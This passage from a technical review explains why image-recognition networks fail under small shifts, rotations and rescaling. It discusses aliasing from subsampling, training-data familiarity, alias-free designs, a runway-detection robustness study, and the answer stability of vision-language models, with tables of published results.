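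In the example with one angle, the search selected only the box from 9° to 27° after round one. By this measure, the remaining area was 33% of the range, and the failure at −12° was in the other 67%. After round two, the search also selected the box that contained the failure, and the remaining area rose to 44%. If the search had proved a region safe, that region couldn't become part of the remaining area again.

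As a next step, Theau and Ducoffe propose using slower formal methods to examine only the areas that GeoRobust has singled out. This could show whether those areas are safe, but it couldn't certify the system unless it also covered the other 80%.

The scoring also mixes missing positions with wrong ones. If the network misses the runway or finds fewer than four corners, the solver can't calculate a position, and the study records an error of 5,000 metres. Counting this as a failure is reasonable, but a system that reports no position can warn the crew, while one that reports a position 1,500 metres off may mislead them. An engineer can't tell from a 5,000-metre score whether the position was missing or wrong, and such scores can raise the median error even if no calculated position is that far off.

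The fixed score also creates a jump where the network stops detecting the runway. No finite K can limit the slope there, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies. Theau and Ducoffe state that their theorem requires the network to keep selecting the same detected runway and the corners to stay in a usable arrangement, but they don't show that these conditions held on the images they tested.

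They also exclude shifts, for the related reason that a shift can make the network switch from one detected object to another. Shifts are an ordinary hazard, though, because the runway moves sideways in the picture whenever the aircraft's nose turns slightly away from it. The results therefore don't cover combinations of roll and shift, which were much more harmful than either change alone in the earlier tests on classifiers.

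Finally, the study measures how much roll makes the system fail on more than 90% of pictures at different distances from the runway. It tests angles up to 45° and describes that limit as a "guaranteed robustness zone" when an attack reaches it without success. Its own results contradict this. APGD reached 45° without success at most distances, but GeoRobust needed only about 15° for pictures taken within 2,600 metres of the runway and about 30° for most of the others. An attack's lack of success doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may still succeed, and this applies to GeoRobust too.

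Only a method such as relaxation could give a real guarantee. Ducoffe also helped develop the 2026 relaxation method, which so far handles only classifiers. Cohen and colleagues name runway detection as the next step.

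## One-pixel shifts: why networks built from convolutions are not invariant

The attacks in the earlier sections don't explain why a network fails when an image is transformed. Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving a photograph by a single pixel could change a network's label almost 30% of the time. Failures under shifts are the hardest to understand because a convolutional network uses the same filters at every position, so it ought to recognise an object wherever it lies. Fukushima made this argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

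### Features that move and outputs that stay the same

A filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. If a dog in the image moves five pixels to the right, the responses to its ears move five pixels too. This property is called equivariance. For an image I, a shift g and a calculation f, it means that f(g(I)) = g(f(I)). Invariance means that the output doesn't change at all, so f(g(I)) = f(I). A label should be invariant, but the features that lead to it only need to be equivariant.

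Global average pooling turns shift equivariance into shift invariance, because the average of a feature map doesn't depend on where the responses are. A network made only of convolutions followed by this average would be invariant to whole-pixel shifts of any object that stays inside the frame, even an object unlike anything in its training data.

Most networks also subsample to save computation, by keeping only every second response in each direction in several layers. For example, a network might apply a filter with the weights (−1, 2, −1), which responds to thin lines, to a row of eight pixels with one bright line. It then sets negative responses to zero, keeps the responses at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and adds them up.

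| Picture | Responses | Kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 2 |

A shift of one pixel removes the response, and a shift of two pixels restores it. The convolution is still equivariant, but the values kept after subsampling are not. Subsampling factors multiply, so after five halvings of the resolution, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to leave the sum unchanged. Azulay and Weiss put the total factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 shifts.

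This problem is called aliasing in signal processing. According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A sharp spike changes too quickly for samples at every second position to capture it fully.

The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss give an example with the blur weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). Depending on where the spike is, the kept values are 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, and both rows add up to 8. But the next layer of a network usually applies a threshold. If it subtracts 5 and sets negative values to zero, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a 1. (The published example shows 6, the value before the subtraction.) Blurring therefore guarantees invariance in a purely linear system but not in a neural network.

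### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-trained networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures in four ways:

- **Crop.** Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size. For the second picture, move the square one pixel diagonally before cutting.
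- **Black background.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled background.** Do the same, but fill the canvas with colours that continue the edges of the photograph.
- **Resizing.** Leave the small photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

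A person can't see the difference between the images in any of these pairs. The table gives, for two of the four methods, the percentage of pairs on which the network's top label changed.

| Network | Library | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14 | 29 |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

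These rates were measured by giving each picture one small shift chosen in advance, whereas Manitest or ManiFool would search for the most harmful shift for each picture. Some of the label changes occurred even though the network's top two labels were not nearly tied. In the worst case in the table, the probability the network assigned to its original label changed by 9 percentage points on average.

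The rate differs more between the two versions of ResNet-50 than between the PyTorch versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so the architecture alone doesn't determine it.

Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth as the subsampling steps accumulated. Kanbak and colleagues found higher invariance scores in deeper networks. Both results can hold because Kanbak and colleagues compared whole networks by the average distance to a failure, and a network can fail at one pixel on a few pictures while tolerating large transformations on the rest.

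### Photographers' habits

Because of aliasing, a network isn't automatically invariant to shifts, but it could still learn to be. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, so the network is as likely to train on a picture as on the same picture moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance mainly for pictures like those in the training set, and they call this limited result partial invariance.

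Those pictures have limited variety. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier category and found that almost every photograph was a centred close-up of the face. A network can classify all of these close-ups correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier in the corner of a picture. The training loss measures errors only on the training pictures, so it doesn't penalise the network for failing on others.

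In experiments, when the photograph filled nearly the whole canvas, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When the photograph was only 100 pixels across, the rate for the newer networks was about 30%.

They then used only the crop method and measured how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest training pictures, using ResNet-50's features. The rate was close to zero for the most similar pictures and close to 30% for the least similar.

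Finally, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of augmentation. One shrank pictures and moved them around on a black background, and the other enlarged and cropped them. Each helped mainly with test pictures made the same way. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures padded with black lost some of their robustness when the padding was mirrored instead.

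The second result has another possible explanation. A network is usually less confident about unusual pictures, so these pictures may already lie near a decision boundary, where any small change can switch the label. Azulay and Weiss report that another network's confidence also predicts the failures, though apparently less well than similarity to the training set does. This favours their explanation but doesn't rule out the other one.

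Retraining networks with a blur before each subsampling step helped only partly, as they still changed their labels on about 15% of the black-background pairs. On CIFAR-10, a network without any subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts, even at image sizes not used in training, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with subsampling. On large photographs, however, removing subsampling takes too much computation to be practical.

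### Realistic shifts in newer networks

When a camera turns slightly, a column of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new column enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224-by-224-pixel window across it. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every possible window. Their main experiments cover shifts but not changes of size.

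The networks included ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and two vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, trained on far larger collections than ImageNet. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on unlabeled images. AFC is a convolutional network whose design removes aliasing.

Shifman and Weiss checked whether any shift up to a given size changed a network's label for a photograph. They also used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which at least one shift changed the result.

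| Network | Label, up to 1 pixel | Label, up to 9 pixels | Most similar picture, up to 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 30 | 54 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 10 | 25 | 41 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 6 | 14 | 34 |
| OpenCLIP | 15 | 35 | 43 |
| DINOv2 | 7 | 16 | 38 |
| AFC | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The study's headline figure, a significant change for about 40% of test images, refers to the last column. That test is very strict because two photographs of golf balls may be almost equally similar to a third, so a tiny change in the features is enough to swap them. Label changes were much rarer, especially when the shift was chosen at random rather than by a search. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 2.4% of photographs and ResNet-50's on 5.5%, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss had measured with crops.

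More training data didn't clearly make labels more stable. The large ConvNeXt was trained only on ImageNet, yet its labels were slightly more stable than DINOv2's. OpenCLIP had the least stable labels, but they came from a simpler method that compares images with stored examples, and its accuracy was only 69%, against 84% for DINOv2.

### Designs that guarantee shift invariance

AFC's guarantee covers cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves on one side reappears on the other. A realistic shift brings new content into the picture, so the guarantee no longer applies. AFC had the fewest label changes for one-pixel shifts, but at nine pixels it was only slightly ahead of the large ConvNeXt, which was more accurate (83% against 75%).

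Another design, adaptive polyphase sampling, selects which responses to keep based on the picture. In the row of eight pixels, it would compare the odd positions with the even ones and keep the set with the stronger responses. The sum would then be 2 wherever the line was. But a half-pixel shift spreads the line over an odd and an even position, so neither set captures it fully.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared this design with its own, which filters out fine detail before each subsampling step and around each threshold-like operation. All three networks below are versions of XCiT, a vision transformer. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each network labelled correctly under the worst cyclic shift tested.

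| Network | Original pictures | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XCiT | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

Polyphase sampling loses no accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, but it loses three points when images shift in half-pixel steps. The alias-free version loses less than one point in either test, though the extra filtering makes it slower.

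Shifman and Weiss suggest a remedy that requires no new network. A fixed rule scores every window of 140 by 140 pixels inside the picture, and only the highest-scoring window goes to the network. If the picture moves by one pixel, the same window normally scores highest again, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The rule needn't find the object. A filter of random numbers worked about as well as one designed to pick out large blobs.

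The method fails only if the best window moves out of the frame or a better one moves in. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 85 × 85 possible windows. Across all shifts of up to one pixel, 87 × 87 windows appear in the frame at least once, and 83 × 83 are always inside it. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, it stays the same with probability (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, this drops to 42%. In practice the label stayed the same more often than this, because the network often gives two different windows the same label. The random filter reduced the share of photographs on which one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's label from 6.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

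### Image-text models in 2025 and 2026

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (November 2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya tried eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, two rotations of 30° and one reduction to 90% of the original size. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which at least one of these changes altered the model's answer.

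| Model | Shifts | Rotations | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| InternVL | 14 | 21 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 14 | 2 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because eight shifts give a model more chances to change its answer than one rescaling does. When each altered picture is counted separately, GPT-4o changed its answer 8% of the time for shifts, rotations and rescaling alike. Phi-3.5-Vision changed its answer on 5% of shifted pictures, 16% of rotated ones and 2% of rescaled ones, so rotation was still its main problem.

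Some of the changes in answers after rotation are legitimate, since the right answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may depend on the picture's orientation. But Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out such questions and found that rotation also changed many answers that shouldn't depend on orientation. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In April 2026, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested later models on a different task. Each model received two pictures and had to decide whether one was a rotated copy of the other. For photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85%. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, the figures fell to 70% and 55%. Rescaling was easier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 99.8% accuracy on photographs and 82.6%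 on characters.

The study attributes the gap to familiarity, which would fit Azulay and Weiss's explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are consistent with this, at 89% accuracy on printed English letters and 77% on the 50 scripts. But GPT-5.2 was about equally accurate on both (74% and 76%). The task also doesn't test whether a model gives a rotated image the same label. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 0.5% of the rotated photographs because it answered "no" to almost every pair, but it might still name the objects in them correctly.

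### Why a gain for shifts need not help with rotation

Fully connected layers, like subsampling, prevent shift invariance in some older networks. VGG-16 ends in these layers, which give every position in the last feature maps its own weights, so the same feature affects the output differently in a different place. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026) tested global average pooling as a remedy, using 160 ImageNet classes and shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. Compared with centred pictures, shifts reduced accuracy by an average of 0.09 in the ordinary VGG-16 and 0.05 in a version with this pooling after several of its layers.

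The benefit didn't extend to rotation or scaling. Under rotations of up to 20°, the ordinary network was more accurate than the version that had done best on shifts. This makes sense because pooling discards only the position of a response. A filter for horizontal edges responds to them anywhere in the picture, but it responds less to a tilted edge, and averaging can't restore the missing response. When an object is enlarged, the same filter covers a smaller part of it.

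Pooling didn't remove aliasing either. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digit moved, peaking at every second pixel with subsampling by two and at every third with subsampling by three, as expected from the row of eight pixels.

Rotation also requires interpolation, unlike shifts by whole pixels. If the bright line from the earlier example shifts by half a pixel, bilinear interpolation spreads it across two neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.5. The filter then responds with 0.5 at each, so the total falls from 2 to 1 even if the network keeps every response.

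Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, measured how well ResNet-50's features follow shifts and rotations. They shifted or rotated a picture, calculated its features, moved the features back and correlated them with the original picture's features. Perfect equivariance would give a correlation of 1.

| ResNet-50 features after | Shifts | Rotations |
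|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Block 2 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Block 3 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Block 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Rotations did worse than shifts in every block. Lao and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they say are hard to separate. One is interpolation, and the other is that convolution repeats its filters across positions but not across angles. They don't match the rotations to the shifts by size, so part of the gap may be because the rotations changed the picture more.

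Other results suggest that interpolation isn't the main cause. A quarter turn of a square picture needs no interpolation, because every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to mark the objects in photographs, again moving the features back before scoring them. The score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, was 0.76 for both the original and the cyclically shifted pictures, but 0.46 after a quarter turn.

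Half-pixel shifts test the opposite case, interpolation without rotation. In *Alias-Free ViT*, the ordinary XCiT kept its label under 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% of random shifts in half-pixel steps. The difference is small, but the study used a sharper interpolation method than the bilinear one used in most of the attacks.

### What a smallest-transformation score can detect

An invariance score can reflect failures caused by subsampling, unfamiliar pictures or interpolation only if the search tries the transformations where they occur. Manitest's half-pixel steps include every one-pixel shift. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet grid has shifts of 0, 12 and 24 pixels, so on its own it never tests an odd shift. These shifts are all multiples of four, the factor by which ResNet-50's first two subsampling steps together reduce the picture, so they avoid the aliasing that those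 two steps cause.

Separate scores for shifts and rotations can reveal an improvement that affects only one of them, as with pooling, but no score shows the cause of a failure. Suppose a one-pixel shift changes the label of a photograph. The subsampling may have lost an important response, or the photograph may have been so close to a decision boundary that almost any change would have altered its label. The score is equally low in both cases. If the original label returned at a shift of two pixels, that would suggest subsampling was the cause, but the score doesn't include this information.

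Mapping the classifier's label over many shifts would show such a pattern. Restricting the search to whole-pixel shifts would rule out interpolation. This restriction is easy to apply in Manitest, which searches a grid, but not in ManiFool, which moves continuously.

Realistic shifts lie off the transformation manifold, because they bring in a new column of scenery that isn't in the original picture. The attacks fill that column with black or mirrored pixels. Measuring failures on realistic shifts requires starting from a larger photograph and moving a window across it, as Shifman and Weiss did.
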